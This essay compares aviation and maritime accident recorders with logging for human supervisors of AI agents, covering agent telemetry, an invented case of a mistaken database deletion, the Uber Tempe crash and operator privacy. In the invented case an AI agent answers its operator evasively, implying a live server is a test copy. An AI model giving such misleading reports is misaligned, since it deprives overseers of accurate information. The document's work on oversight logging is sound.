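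ICAO treats screen capture as an addition to the flight data recorder, not a replacement, because a display can freeze. Suppose an engine overheats while its temperature display is stuck at a normal value. The flight data recorder would show the rising temperature, and the screen recording would show why the pilots did nothing. If investigators instead fed the machine log into a working copy of the display software, as the previous section suggested for the water company, they would see the correct temperature and might wrongly conclude that the pilots had ignored it.

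The flight data recorder can store a switch's position, a camera can film it, and the cockpit microphone can pick up a switch that makes a distinctive sound. Screen capture works for touchscreen buttons. But a recorder can miss a brief press. In ICAO's example, the recorder takes a reading every 250 milliseconds and a pilot presses a button for 200 milliseconds, so the press could fall between two readings. The button's electronics therefore hold the signal for 500 milliseconds. The system that the button controls switches on one second after the press.

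The record then contains the press and the system's response as separate events. It also captures ICAO's other example, in which a pilot presses a button when the system is already on. This might be a slip, or it might mean the pilot believed the system was off. ICAO warns that if a switch has no such hold, a brief movement between two readings may not be recorded.

### Messages, and what to record first

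Aviation already records one kind of display in more detail. Air traffic controllers can send instructions to an aircraft as text over a data link, and the crew can reply the same way. The Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka requires aircraft to record every such message, in both directions, if the messages authorize or control the aircraft's path. As far as practicable, the aircraft must also record when each message appeared in front of the crew and when they responded. According to the rules, investigators need the time of display to establish the order of events on board.

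A data-link record contains the message, the time it appeared and the time of the answer, which is close to what the water company lacked. An investigator could see that a crew had answered a long instruction after two seconds, and could reasonably suspect that nobody had read all of it. The data-link rule also covers many more aircraft than the rule on cockpit displays. It applies to any aircraft that received its first certificate of airworthiness in 2016 or later, however old the design, if the aircraft uses these messages and must carry a voice recorder.

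For manufacturers that have spare room on the flight data recorder, the rules list display information to consider adding, in this order:

1. What the crew selected for the intended flight path, such as altitude and airspeed, and the automation's modes if nothing else records them.
2. Which view each display was in.
3. Warnings and alerts.
4. Which emergency procedure or checklist page was on the screen.

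These items take up far less space than pictures. The second would have been useful in the Nepal accident, where confusion about the map's orientation may have contributed. A single "PLAN" entry, the Airbus setting with north at the top, would have shown investigators how the map was oriented. However, manufacturers only have to consider the list.

Flight data recorders already store some of what the crew was shown and what it selected, where the aircraft has the data. The rules call for the selected altitude, speed and heading once a second, and the format of each pilot's display every four seconds. For types whose certification application dates from 2023 or later, they also call for the flight director's commands, which were not recorded on flight 447. The pressure setting that calibrates the altimeter needs recording only once every 64 seconds, so a pilot could enter a wrong setting and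 correct it within a minute without the recorder capturing the error.

### Why the standard has hardly taken effect

Few airliners, if any, can be flying under the interface standard yet, because it covers only designs from 2023 onward and a new airliner usually takes years to get from application to service. More importantly, Sri Lanka's rules define the application date as that of the original type, not of later variants. A manufacturer can therefore keep updating an old design for decades without having to record its displays. The Boeing 737s built today, for example, derive from a design that regulators first approved in 1967.

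ICAO could have applied the requirement to all newly built aircraft, as it did for 25-hour voice recorders. The equipment would have spread much sooner, but manufacturers would have had to fit it to cockpits not designed for it, including those whose display units generate their own images.

Adoption also depends on each country. Sri Lanka's rules have sections on these recordings, as do the flight recorder requirements from Singapore's aviation regulator, CAAS, and the regulations from the SADC Aviation Safety Organization, which serves southern African states. It is less clear whether the United States and the European Union, where Boeing and Airbus certify their designs, have made the recordings compulsory.

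The evidence for the standard therefore comes mostly from accidents in which investigators did not have such recordings. ICAO reports that investigators found the recordings very useful when they had them, but that experience with image recorders is limited. Some of that experience comes from lightweight recorders. Under Sri Lanka's rules, for instance, small turbine aircraft may carry a camera pointed at the instruments instead of a flight data recorder.

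Ships have kept a similar record for longer. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, requires passenger ships and larger cargo ships on international voyages to carry voyage data recorders. These store the radar picture, the ship's position and speed, and the sound on the bridge. The agency's 2012 performance standard added the electronic chart and requires replays to reproduce the whole display as it was at the time. After a collision, an investigator can check whether the other vessel was on the radar screen and what range the officer had set, but still has to find out whether anyone on the bridge was looking at the screen.

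## What an AI system's log would need to contain

ICAO could list in advance which cockpit displays to record because an airliner's screens are much the same on every flight. People who supervise AI systems mostly read text that may differ each time, and many can type questions and get answers. A record of their interface has to preserve the text they read, the questions they type and the answers they get, along with the alerts and mode settings that aircraft also have.

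### Seven groups of fields

The table below shows one possible design. It uses short names for the four breakdowns described earlier: the information was *not shown*, *not noticed* or *misunderstood*, or the operator understood it but *did not act*, sometimes because she could not.

| Field group | What to store | Breakdown it helps to identify | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
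| Content as displayed | The exact text, when each part appeared, and which parts were folded away or off screen | Not shown, misunderstood | Whether the operator could have read the fact that mattered |
| Alerts | Every alert the system raised, whether the screen displayed or suppressed it, when the operator acknowledged it, and the number of recent alerts | Not shown, not noticed | The difference between an alert the operator missed and one that never appeared |
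| Questions and answers | What the operator asked and the full answer, with times | Misunderstood | Written evidence of what the operator was unsure about |
| Interventions | Each approval, refusal, correction, override or stop, the options on offer, the time taken, and the exact action concerned | Not noticed, did not act | Whether the operator had enough time and a usable way to refuse |
| Autonomy mode | How much the system could do without asking, who or what changed that, and how the screen indicated it | Not noticed, misunderstood | Whether the operator was expecting the behavior of a different mode |
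| Handovers | Who passed control to whom, when, with what information, and whether the second person accepted | Not shown, misunderstood | Who was supervising, and what they knew when they started |
| Versions and clock | Versions of the model, its instructions and the interface, all on one clock | All four, indirectly | The order of events, and the means to rebuild the screen |

For the first row, "displayed" has to mean visible to the operator. A web console can record the size of the window, how far the operator has scrolled, which sections she has opened, and whether another window covers the page. Without these details, the company can prove only that it sent the text to her computer. A screenshot would capture most of these details at once, but text is easier to search, and a screenshot may include a private message open beside the console.

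The log needs to include warnings that never reached the screen, because consoles often group alerts, delay them or limit how many appear. Without that record, an investigator couldn't tell whether an operator ignored a warning or never received it. The log also needs a count of recent warnings, since people are more likely to overlook the fortieth in an hour than the first. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists alert overload among the ways that monitoring can fail, and recommends that designers specify, for each condition they monitor, who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. If the log stored that person's role with the alert, an investigator could check whether the warning went to anyone who could act on it. An acknowledgment is weaker evidence that the operator understood the warning, since they may have clicked it away just to see what was underneath.

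The operator's typed questions are the closest evidence in this record of what she was thinking. Each question shows what she was unsure about at the time, and the answer shows what information she had afterwards. The record omits questions she asks colleagues aloud, so an empty field does not mean she had no doubts.

The time an operator takes to approve a request is easy to misinterpret. In many chat interfaces, the text appears gradually and the Approve button comes last. An operator who reads the text as it appears may have finished by then and can reasonably click a second later. Another may leave the request open during lunch and approve it unread after forty minutes. The log should record when the text appeared, when the button appeared, and when the page was in front of the operator.

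The log also needs to link each approval to the exact action it authorized. An entry marked only "approved" may mean that the operator approved one command, every command of that type, or anything the agent does until the session ends. If the log stores the approved command and the executed command under the same identifier, an investigator can immediately see whether they differ.

A misunderstanding about the autonomy mode can look like carelessness. Suppose an operator believes that her agent is in a trial mode, in which it lists the files it would delete without deleting them. She has little reason to study each list. If a colleague has switched the agent to live operation, she may be approving deletions quickly because she is wrong about the mode, not because she is inattentive. The log should include how the screen indicated the change, because a red banner is easier to notice than a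 missing icon.

Handovers between operators create a similar problem. The survey of robots recommends that a handover explain the active task and the system's limitations, information that is also useful when one person relieves another at a console. A company can save a written handover note, but it will lose a spoken handover unless it records audio.

All of this depends on a common clock. If the operator's computer runs five seconds behind the server, an approval that took four seconds may seem to come before the request. The computer can report when things appeared on its screen, but the company has to measure the difference between the clocks and correct for it.

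### Why the exact words matter

A cockpit display shows data using a fixed set of symbols, so investigators who have the data and the software can work out much of what it displayed, as they did for flight 447. On an AI console, a language model often writes the summary the operator reads, and it writes a new one for every request.

A rerun may therefore produce different words. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the random seed and the temperature, a setting that affects how much a model's output varies, but these are of limited use if the model has changed since. If a rerun proposes the same deletion in different words, the investigator learns something useful about the machine but may learn nothing about the operator, who could have read "the archive copy" where the rerun has "the production database".

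The summary may also not match the action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer's operating system. *Monitoring*, the agent's logging documentation, lists a description and the full command as separate details of each shell command. A description such as "remove old build files" could accompany a command that removes much more. The log would therefore need to contain both the description, which may have reassured the operator, and the command the computer ran.

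An accurate summary can go out of date between the request and the action. Anthropic notes that a permission decision can change the input a tool receives, so the details logged with the decision may differ from those logged with the result. Such a change can be a safeguard, for example if a company's script narrows a deletion to one folder. But an investigator who finds only the final command may wrongly assume that the operator saw it in that form.

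The log would need to record what the operator was shown as well as what the model produced, because software may shorten a response, filter it or collapse part of it. Claude Code's log has one field that does this directly. When a model refuses a request and a second model takes over, the entry for the refusal can record that a retry had already happened, so the user did not see the refusal. A similar field for every summary would remove a good deal of guesswork about what the operator saw.

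An investigator also cannot rely on asking the agent afterwards what it told the operator. When a conversation grows long, Claude Code can compact it, replacing earlier parts with a summary to save space. The operator may remember a sentence that is no longer in the model's context. Without the original text, the investigator would be comparing the operator's memory with an account the model wrote afterwards.

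Companies can log just the version of the interface for fixed labels and menus, provided that they keep a copy of that version. The log would need to include any text that a model writes, because no other record contains it. A 300-word summary takes up about two kilobytes, so space alone is a weak reason to discard it.

### A deletion that looked routine

In an invented example, an online furniture shop uses an AI agent to free up server space. One server, db-7, held an archive of old orders until March. It now holds production data, the live orders the business runs on, but the agent's notes still describe it as the archive. Deleting the archive would be harmless because the shop keeps another copy.

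The agent sends its operator a request to approve a deletion on db-7, with a 300-word summary that describes the target as "the archive copy". She approves the request after four seconds, and the shop loses its live orders.

A basic machine log contains the command, the time and the employee's approval. An investigator reading it would learn that the employee took seconds to approve deleting production data, and would probably recommend more training.

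A complete machine log, of the kind that Ezell and colleagues propose, is far more useful. It includes the agent's outdated notes, which explain why it chose the wrong server, and its conversation with the operator. Fourteen minutes before the deletion, the operator asked, "Is db-7 the test copy?" The agent replied, "I ran the script on a copy first and it finished without errors." This was true but did not answer her question, and she could easily have taken it as a yes.

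The investigator can now recommend correcting the notes and improving the agent's answers. Until she sees the fuller record, she may still blame the operator for the rest, because the name db-7 appears near the end of the summary and someone who read that far might have stopped to check it.

| Time | Entry in the fuller record | In a complete machine log? |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:20 | The operator takes over from a colleague, whose note reads "cleanup tested, ready to run" | No |
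| 14:00:20 | The agent is in a mode that requires approval for deletions, and a label at the top of the screen gives the mode | The mode, but not the label |
| 14:12:31 | The operator asks whether db-7 is the test copy | Yes |
| 14:12:40 | The agent gives its ambiguous answer | Yes |
| 14:26:05 | The database warns that customers are connected to db-7, but the console suppresses the warning because it has already displayed 20 that hour | The warning, but not its suppression |
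| 14:26:06 | The summary and the Approve button appear together, with "the archive copy" in the first line and the name db-7 folded away under "Details" | The text, but not which part was visible |
| 14:26:10 | The operator approves without opening "Details" | The approval only |
| 14:26:11 | The agent deletes the live orders | Yes |

*All versions were the same throughout, and every entry uses one clock.*

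The summary and the button appeared together, so she had four seconds at most to read. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, she could have read 16 words, enough for the first line but not the whole summary. Reading every visible word would not have helped either, because none of them named the server or mentioned live orders, and the only warning that might have alerted her never appeared.

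The main problem was therefore that the interface did not show her what she needed. An investigator could recommend that the approval screen always display the server's name and current use, taken directly from the database rather than from the model's text. The investigator could also recommend that the shop exempt warnings about connected customers from the hourly limit. The machine log alone would not lead to either recommendation, because it contains both the server's name and the warning, and an investigator might assume that the operator had seen them.

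A slightly different record would suggest a different explanation. If "Details" had been open and the warning had been on the screen in red, it would be much more likely that she failed to notice the warning. If the label had indicated trial mode while the agent was live, she might have approved the request believing that nothing would happen. If she had pressed Stop at 14:26:12 and the deletion had continued, the investigator would need to find out why the button did not work.

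The record does not show what she believed. The agent's answer and her colleague's note may have convinced her that db-7 was the test copy. She may have trusted the words "the archive copy", or clicked out of habit without forming any belief about the target. Her question at 14:12 is good evidence that she was unsure then, but not that she was still unsure at 14:26. Some of this uncertainty makes no practical difference, because a screen that displayed "live customer orders" would have contradicted her whether she thought she was deleting the test copy or the archive.

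### What agent products record now

Developers of AI agents already record many approvals. They record much less about what people saw when they gave them.

Claude Code can send its logs to a company's own monitoring system through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software. Once the company switches this on, Claude Code logs an event for each decision about whether the agent may use a tool, for example to run a command or edit a file. As of September 2026, the event records whether the decision was to accept or reject, and its source, such as the user, one of the company's own scripts or the existing settings. The log also distinguishes a user who chose "No" from one who dismissed the request without answering.

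Some of these labels cover more than one situation. The log records "user_temporary" both when a user clicks "Yes" once and when the user allows file edits for the rest of the session. In the interactive terminal, later edits under that session permission carry the label "config", which also covers company policy and tools that are inherently safe. Anthropic states that the event doesn't indicate which of these applied. An investigator who finds "config" beside a harmful edit may be unable to tell from that event whether the user's earlier click or an administrator's rule allowed the edit.

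The same label can also mean different things in different settings and versions. When software runs Claude Code without the interactive terminal, actions that match an earlier approval may again appear as "user_temporary", although nobody answered a new request. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged some technical failures of the permission request as rejections by the user, so someone who studied older logs without checking the version could count refusals that no person had made.

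When a company collects traces (timed records of each step in a task), Claude Code records how many milliseconds it waited for a permission decision. Each entry in its log of mode changes gives the old mode, the new mode and often the trigger, such as a keyboard shortcut. None of the fields listed for that event describes how the terminal showed the change to the user.

By default, the log stores the length of the user's prompt and of the model's response, but not their text, and it omits the details of commands. Companies can choose to log the text and the details. The defaults protect users' privacy, but they also leave out most of what an investigator would need to understand a misreading. If the furniture shop had used Claude Code with its default log settings, the operator's question about the test copy would appear as a prompt of 22 characters.

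The most obvious gap is the permission request. Claude Code's documentation lists an event for the decision, but none that records when the request appears on screen or what text the user sees. It does list an event for customer feedback surveys, which records when a survey appeared and gives it an identifier that links it to the user's response. A permission request could have the same kind of entry.

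Interruptions also leave less evidence than approvals. The listed events include a user dismissing a permission request, but there is no separate event for a user stopping the agent mid-task. Such a stop can be valuable evidence because it may show when the user realized something was wrong.

Companies can fill some of these gaps themselves. Claude Code can run a company's script when it needs permission, and the script receives an identifier that also appears in the log. The script could save the details of each request under that identifier, but the company would still have to work out how the terminal displayed them.

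Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, has a similar log. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that the log records whether the user approved an action, the user rejected it, or it went ahead under existing permissions. Anthropic's technical reference for Cowork lists the same six sources for a decision that Claude Code uses, such as "user_temporary" and "user_reject". A shared identifier connects the events that follow from one prompt, so a company can reconstruct what Claude did in response. This is a good basis for a machine log, but the identifier can only connect events that the software records.

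Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can record more about the user's side of the work. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) observes that ordinary security logs "mostly answer what happened" and leave investigators to find out why. Codex can export users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results, and decisions to allow or block network access. OpenAI's example configuration includes the text of prompts in the logs. *Codex CLI Observability* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's guide to these logs, says that prompts are otherwise redacted. It also says that each session begins with an entry for the approval policy in force, which would help an investigator establish when the agent was supposed to ask for approval. But in April 2026, Codex sent no telemetry when it ran as a server for other software.

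A log has to show whether a person or an AI agent approved an action. In OpenAI's Auto-review feature, a second AI agent examines some of the actions that would otherwise need a user's permission. It can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorization. A change to Codex's code in March 2026 gave these approvals their own label. Without that label, an investigator might try to find out how a user misread a request that the user never saw.

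OpenAI also uses an AI agent to read Codex logs after a security alert and pass its analysis to the security team. This makes it practical to examine many alerts, but it adds another model-written summary. Investigators who want to know what an operator saw would still need to check the original log entries.

Products from different companies could record these things in a common format. OpenTelemetry is developing shared names for the events and details in AI agents' logs. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* (April 2026 version) lists eight standard operations, including chatting with a model, creating an agent and using a tool. The list has no operation for a person's approval or for showing information to a person. Recording the text of messages is optional.

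TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader*, a commentary on these conventions, points out that they also have no field for a human approval decision and no link between an approval and the action it authorized. They do have fields for rating the quality of a model's output. The commentary argues that this set of fields suits developers who want to improve a system more than it suits a compliance team that must show people were overseeing it.

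Companies can add their own fields, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, but an investigator then has to learn what each company's labels mean. The conventions are still open to change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 to revise and version them independently, and that they had no official release by 21 August. VDE notes that the draft ISO/IEC standard does not impose a fixed structure on logs and offers only a sample that companies can adapt. A company could therefore comply whether it included all seven groups of fields or recorded almost nothing about the screen.

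Handovers between operators may be the hardest gap to see. Claude Code attributes commands and edits to the developer who started the session. If a colleague takes over the session at the same computer, the log will still attribute the work to the first developer. If the furniture shop's operators had shared a session this way, an investigator would have asked the wrong person what "the archive copy" had meant to her.

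## The view that the operator should be recorded too

The third view is that logs should also record what the operator looked at, pointed to or said, because this can help distinguish between explanations that fit the same screen and click. The furniture shop's fuller record shows that the words "the archive copy" were on the operator's screen for four seconds before she approved the deletion, but not whether she read them, looked only at the button or was talking to a colleague.

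In June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed soon after take-off, killing 260 people. According to NDTV's *flydubai Scare Renews Debate Over Cockpit Video Recorders*, investigators reported that the engines' fuel switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff", and that one pilot asked the other why he had moved them. The other denied it. Neither the record of the switches nor the record of the conversation shows whose hand was on the switches. ICAO's standard for recording displays and switches would add little in a case like this. A camera with a view of the pilots' hands might have settled the question.

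### What the US and Canadian investigators asked for

The NTSB raised the need for cockpit video after an incident at Kansas City in 1989. It warned that pilots with electronic displays would be able to call up information that neither flight recorder would record. It made its formal request to the FAA in *Safety Recommendation* (2000), a letter that cited the Kansas City incident and four fatal crashes.

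When EgyptAir flight 990 dived into the Atlantic in 1999, its flight data recorder was tracking more than 150 measurements. They showed the autopilot disconnecting, the nose going down about eight seconds later and, during the dive, the engine levers moving to "cut-off". The NTSB warned that investigators might never establish who or what had caused these movements, because they had no pictures of the cockpit.

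The agency asked for two hours of color images on every commercial aircraft that already had to carry both recorders. The images had to show each control, each action and where the crew members were, but the cameras did not have to point at the pilots' faces. The recorder needed its own power supply and a circuit breaker that the crew could not reach in flight. On SilkAir flight 185, which crashed in 1997, the voice recorder had stopped almost six minutes before the data recorder, possibly because somebody had pulled the breakers.

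The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003) addressed small turbine aircraft, many of which carried no recorder. It proposed a single unit with a camera and microphone for these aircraft, at an estimated installed cost of less than $8,000. The year before, a King Air had crashed near Eveleth, Minnesota, killing Senator Paul Wellstone and seven others. At the NTSB's *Public Hearing Concerning Aviation Image Recording* (2004), investigator Frank Hilldrup said the inquiry into the crash could not determine which of the two pilots had been flying.

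Canada's investigators made a similar request after a fire brought down Swissair flight 111 off Nova Scotia in 1998, killing all 229 people on board. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation A03-08* (2003) called on regulators to agree on common requirements for cockpit image recorders. The Board argued that images would establish what happened quickly and objectively, letting investigators concentrate on why.

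The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2015) replaced the US agency's requests of 2000 with new ones for existing and newly built aircraft. It cited two more accidents in support, Air France flight 447 and a UPS cargo flight that crashed at Dubai in 2010 after a fire. Both aircraft had recorded far more data than the rules required.

These accidents do not all support the same kind of recorder.

| Accident | What investigators could not establish | Would a record of displays and switches have been enough? |
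|---|---|---|
| ValuJet 592 (1996) and Swissair 111 (1998) | How much smoke the crew faced, and whether their attempts to clear it worked | No |
| SilkAir 185 (1997) | What happened in the cockpit during the final descent | No, and a camera would have helped only if it kept running |
| EgyptAir 990 (1999) | Who moved the controls, and why | No |
| King Air at Eveleth (2002) | Which pilot was flying, what the pilots could see outside, and what speed the instruments showed | Only for the speed |
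| Air France 447 (2009) | What the right-hand flight screen displayed | Yes, for that question |
| UPS at Dubai (2010) | Instrument readings, switch positions and visibility in the cockpit | For the readings and switches |

The Air France and UPS accidents support an interface record about as strongly as they support a camera. In the other accidents, investigators would need a view of the people or the cockpit, mainly to establish what the crew did and what conditions they faced. A picture of a hand on the engine levers in the EgyptAir accident would identify the person but wouldn't explain why they moved the levers.

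### What cockpit pictures have shown

In July 2005 the FAA, the NTSB and two companies, Securaplane and Physical Optics, tested cameras on an FAA King Air in Atlantic City. They wanted to know whether investigators could read accurate flight data from the pictures at different frame rates and resolutions. The NTSB used the images to derive more than 50 measurements equivalent to those on the flight data recorder.

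The FAA described the results to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada in 2010. It said the test had revealed several weaknesses that would need attention before a requirement was feasible, but its update did not specify them. The NTSB had already noted that lighting, camera position, frame rate and compression affect what a viewer can see. At the frame rate in the earlier storage estimate, about one picture every 0.57 seconds, a camera would miss a 200-millisecond button press roughly two times in three.

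The King Air test supports the 2003 proposal because it suggests that a cheap camera can partly replace a flight data recorder. But the test did not try to determine what the pilot was paying attention to, which is much harder than reading an altimeter from a picture.

A helicopter crash in Alaska in 2013 is better evidence that pictures can reveal a person's mistake. The state's Department of Public Safety had fitted the helicopter with a small overhead camera. According to NTSB slides, the camera stored four hours of cockpit images and sound, and the department had first intended it as a disciplinary tool. The pilot flew into poor visibility at night and could no longer judge by looking outside whether the helicopter was level. The images showed him "caging", or locking, the attitude indicator, which is the instrument that shows this. Without the camera, investigators would probably not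 have known he did so.

Cockpit images can also mislead. The FAA's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025) gives the example of a pilot's foot on a moving rudder pedal. Video cannot show whether the pilot is pushing the pedal or the pedal is moving the foot. The committee accepted that cockpit images help investigators when they supplement other evidence, but it opposed requiring them on airliners.

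When the Transportation Safety Board of Canada closed its file on image recorders in March 2026, no major aviation authority had required them on airliners. The board still believed that they would substantially improve investigations, but it rated the remaining risk as low, partly because investigators have other recorded information. That rating is hard to reconcile with a claim that investigators cannot do their work without images.

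### The Uber crash in Tempe

The closest case involving AI is a road accident in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and Uber relied on her to watch the road and intervene if the system failed.

The vehicle's log recorded the system's failure in detail. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the investigators' finding that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It kept changing its classification, and according to Smart Cities Dive, it recognized an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. The vehicle's data also showed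 that Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel less than a second before impact and braked less than a second after it.

Her late reaction had several possible explanations. She could have been watching the road and failed to see someone in dark clothing, or checking the system's display on the center console, which was part of her job. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the display and had not been using either of her phones. The record of her steering and braking was consistent with her account.

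The inward-facing camera showed the operator looking away from the road for an extended period, toward the bottom of the console, where she had put her phone. Tempe police reviewed nearly 22 minutes of driving and counted 6 minutes and 47 seconds in which she was looking down. Hulu's records showed that a television program had been streaming on her account until about the time of the crash.

Even the camera footage did not settle what she was looking at. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video, while her lawyers later argued that she was only listening to it and was reading work messages on her other phone. Her eyes were off the road in both accounts. The difference matters for prevention, because a company can ban television, but if its own messages are the distraction, it has to redesign the job. The camera also could not show whether she expected the vehicle to brake by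 itself for a pedestrian.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works). Fortune reported that Uber's testing unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Less than five months before the crash, the unit had gone from two operators per vehicle to one. Managers could review footage of their operators, but the NTSB found that they rarely did.

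The footage therefore helped investigators explain Uber's conduct as well as the operator's, because it showed a distraction that Uber could have noticed on earlier trips. But the machine log was enough for another important fix, which was to the software. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

A prosecutor from Yavapai County, Arizona, reviewed the case and announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The office recommended that police have an expert analyze the video to establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. In 2020 a grand jury in Maricopa County, where the crash had happened, charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her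 to three years of supervised probation. The same camera had supplied evidence for both the safety investigation and the case against her. Many operators object to being filmed in large part because footage used to investigate an accident can also be used to prosecute them.

### Recording what an operator attends to

Voice is the easiest record of an operator to collect, and it works best where people have to talk to each other. Two pilots call out settings and question each other's decisions, but someone supervising an AI agent alone may say nothing for hours. The NTSB accepts that audio from a single pilot may reveal less about how a flight was run. Researchers sometimes ask people to think aloud as they work, which is practical in a short study but tiring over a whole shift.

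Gaze tracking is meant to measure where a person looks, in what order and for how long. Most trackers shine infrared light at the eye and film the light's reflection on the cornea. The reflection's position relative to the pupil changes as the eye turns. The operator first looks at several known points so the software can convert these changes into positions on the screen. The software then groups the readings into fixations, which are brief periods when the eye rests on one spot.

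An eye-tracking error of one degree, which is fairly common outside a laboratory, amounts to about a centimeter on a screen 60 centimeters away. That could be two lines of ordinary text. A tracker might show that the furniture shop's operator looked at the summary as well as the button, but it could not easily show that she read "archive". The investigator would also need an interface record made at the same time to know what was on the screen where she looked.

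Driver-monitoring cameras are used for the simpler task of estimating whether a driver is drowsy or looking away from the road. A camera near the steering wheel or mirror tracks the driver's head, eyelids and rough direction of gaze, and software can sound a warning after a few seconds. Volvo had fitted Uber's vehicle with a function for detecting driver alertness, but it was off whenever the computer was driving. It would probably have been little use even if it had been on, because it judged alertness from how the driver steered.

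A camera can monitor a driver without creating a record for investigators. European Union rules require distraction warnings in new cars, but they also forbid these systems from continuously recording or keeping data beyond what the warning needs. A company supervising AI agents could likewise alert an operator who has looked away, without storing her picture. This would give the company some protection against inattention, but after an accident it would know no more about her than what is in the interface record.

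### Asking what an operator understands

Investigators who have only camera and microphone recordings must infer what the operator understood. The alternative is to ask the operator during the task, before the outcome can change what they remember.

The freeze-probe method does this in a simulator. Mica Endsley, whose taxonomy Schulz and colleagues used for anaesthesia, developed the best-known version in the late 1980s and called it the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The water company could use it as follows:

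1. Operators run a simulated night's schedule, with realistic data and workload.
2. At a moment they cannot predict, the simulation stops and the screens go blank.
3. They answer questions from memory, such as which customers valve 31 supplies, whether the clinic is on its main or reserve line, and what will happen to its pressure if the valve closes.
4. The simulation resumes, and the researchers compare the answers with its actual state at the moment it stopped.

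The three questions test whether operators have perceived the facts, understood them and used them to predict what will happen next. If 14 of 20 operators believed that "clinic: reserve line" meant the clinic had a spare supply, the company would learn before anyone was hurt that its label was misleading. The method would not reveal what one operator believed at 02:14 on a particular night, because nobody can freeze a working water network to ask her. Blanking the screens also penalizes operators who know where to find a fact but have not memorized it.

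Real-time probes leave the task running and the screens visible. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed with air traffic controllers, the operator first gets a signal that a question is waiting, accepts it when they have time, and then answers. Researchers treat the delay before accepting as a measure of workload and the speed of a correct answer as a measure of awareness, since someone who knows a fact, or knows where to look for it, should answer sooner than someone who has to search.

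A company could ask operators such questions during live work, but the questions can change what they measure. An operator asked which line supplies the clinic will probably check, even if she had not thought about it before. That may make the closure safer but hide what she would have noticed without the question. Researchers also disagree about how closely the answers to either kind of probe track understanding.

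A stated expectation is a short note that the operator writes just before approving a high-stakes action. The console could keep the Approve button disabled until she writes what the action will affect and how, and whether anyone can reverse it. It would store her words with the time, the text on the screen and the action's identifier.

Pilots already do something similar when they read an air traffic controller's instruction back over the radio so that the controller can catch mistakes. A readback mainly checks that the pilot heard the right words. An operator's stated expectation can show more than that only if she uses her own words, because she could copy "delete the archive copy" from the summary without knowing what was on the server.

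If the furniture shop's operator had written "removes our spare copy of old orders, no effect on customers", investigators would have had much better evidence of a false belief than her four-second approval. Before running the command, the shop could also have checked her sentence against the database's own records rather than the agent's outdated notes. A mismatch could have stopped the deletion.

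## The view that operators should not be recorded

The fourth view is that systems should record the people who run them as little as possible. Airline pilots have argued for this longest, through unions such as the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) in the United States and their international federation, IFALPA. They do not object to recording the aircraft. In a 2022 statement quoted in AIN's *Is It Time for Cockpit Video Recorders?*, ALPA said any new money should go toward recording more and better data from existing systems instead of video.

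The Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Final Report* (2025) contains the most detailed version of the pilots' case. The committee, which advises the FAA, includes airlines, manufacturers and unions. According to a working group's paper attached to the report, pilots' unions around the world will oppose new investigative technologies in airliners until stronger regulations prevent misuse. These technologies include cameras, recorders for text messages between pilots and controllers, and the streaming of flight data. The unions therefore object to more than cameras, but better legal protection could in principle satisfy them.

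### Privacy at work

Cockpit cameras would film thousands of crews who never have an accident to get pictures of the few who do. Pilots told researchers working for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority that being filmed would significantly invade their privacy. In their 2006 study, which the US committee cites, the researchers noted that people find it especially intrusive to have their faces and expressions recorded.

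Some opponents worry about what an employer might do with the pictures on an ordinary day. EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2017-03* (2019) collects reactions to a European proposal on recorders for light aircraft. One commenter, the European Ballooning Federation, feared that companies would use a camera in the basket to judge how well their pilots entertained passengers.

Stuart Lau, who had flown professionally for 35 years, disagreed with pilots who oppose recording. He wrote in AIN that trucks, buses and police cars already carry cameras, and that investigators would open cockpit video only after an accident. His first point is weak because filming those drivers may itself be unjustified. His second is stronger, but it depends on a rule or a design that prevents anyone else from viewing the video.

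EASA's rules for light aircraft require the recorder to have a function that lets the commander alter a cockpit recording so that normal replay or copying can no longer retrieve it. EASA first proposed an erase function, but changed the wording after several people warned that a crew might erase a recording by accident. A company that supervises AI agents could do something similar by locking each shift's recording when the shift ends without incident.

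In case the FAA required cameras anyway, the US committee asked for no rear-facing cameras and no views that explicitly identify the crew. A camera mounted behind the seats could still show which seat a hand reached from, so investigators would lose little evidence under this limit in a case like the Air India crash.

### Discipline and prosecution

Pilots also fear that a recording made for safety will be used as evidence against them. The committee's working paper, citing a 2010 book, counts 57 prosecutions of aviation workers worldwide since 1956. The count includes controllers, mechanics and managers, and it covers prosecutions whether or not they relied on a recording. Airliners also land in countries where FAA rules do not bind prosecutors.

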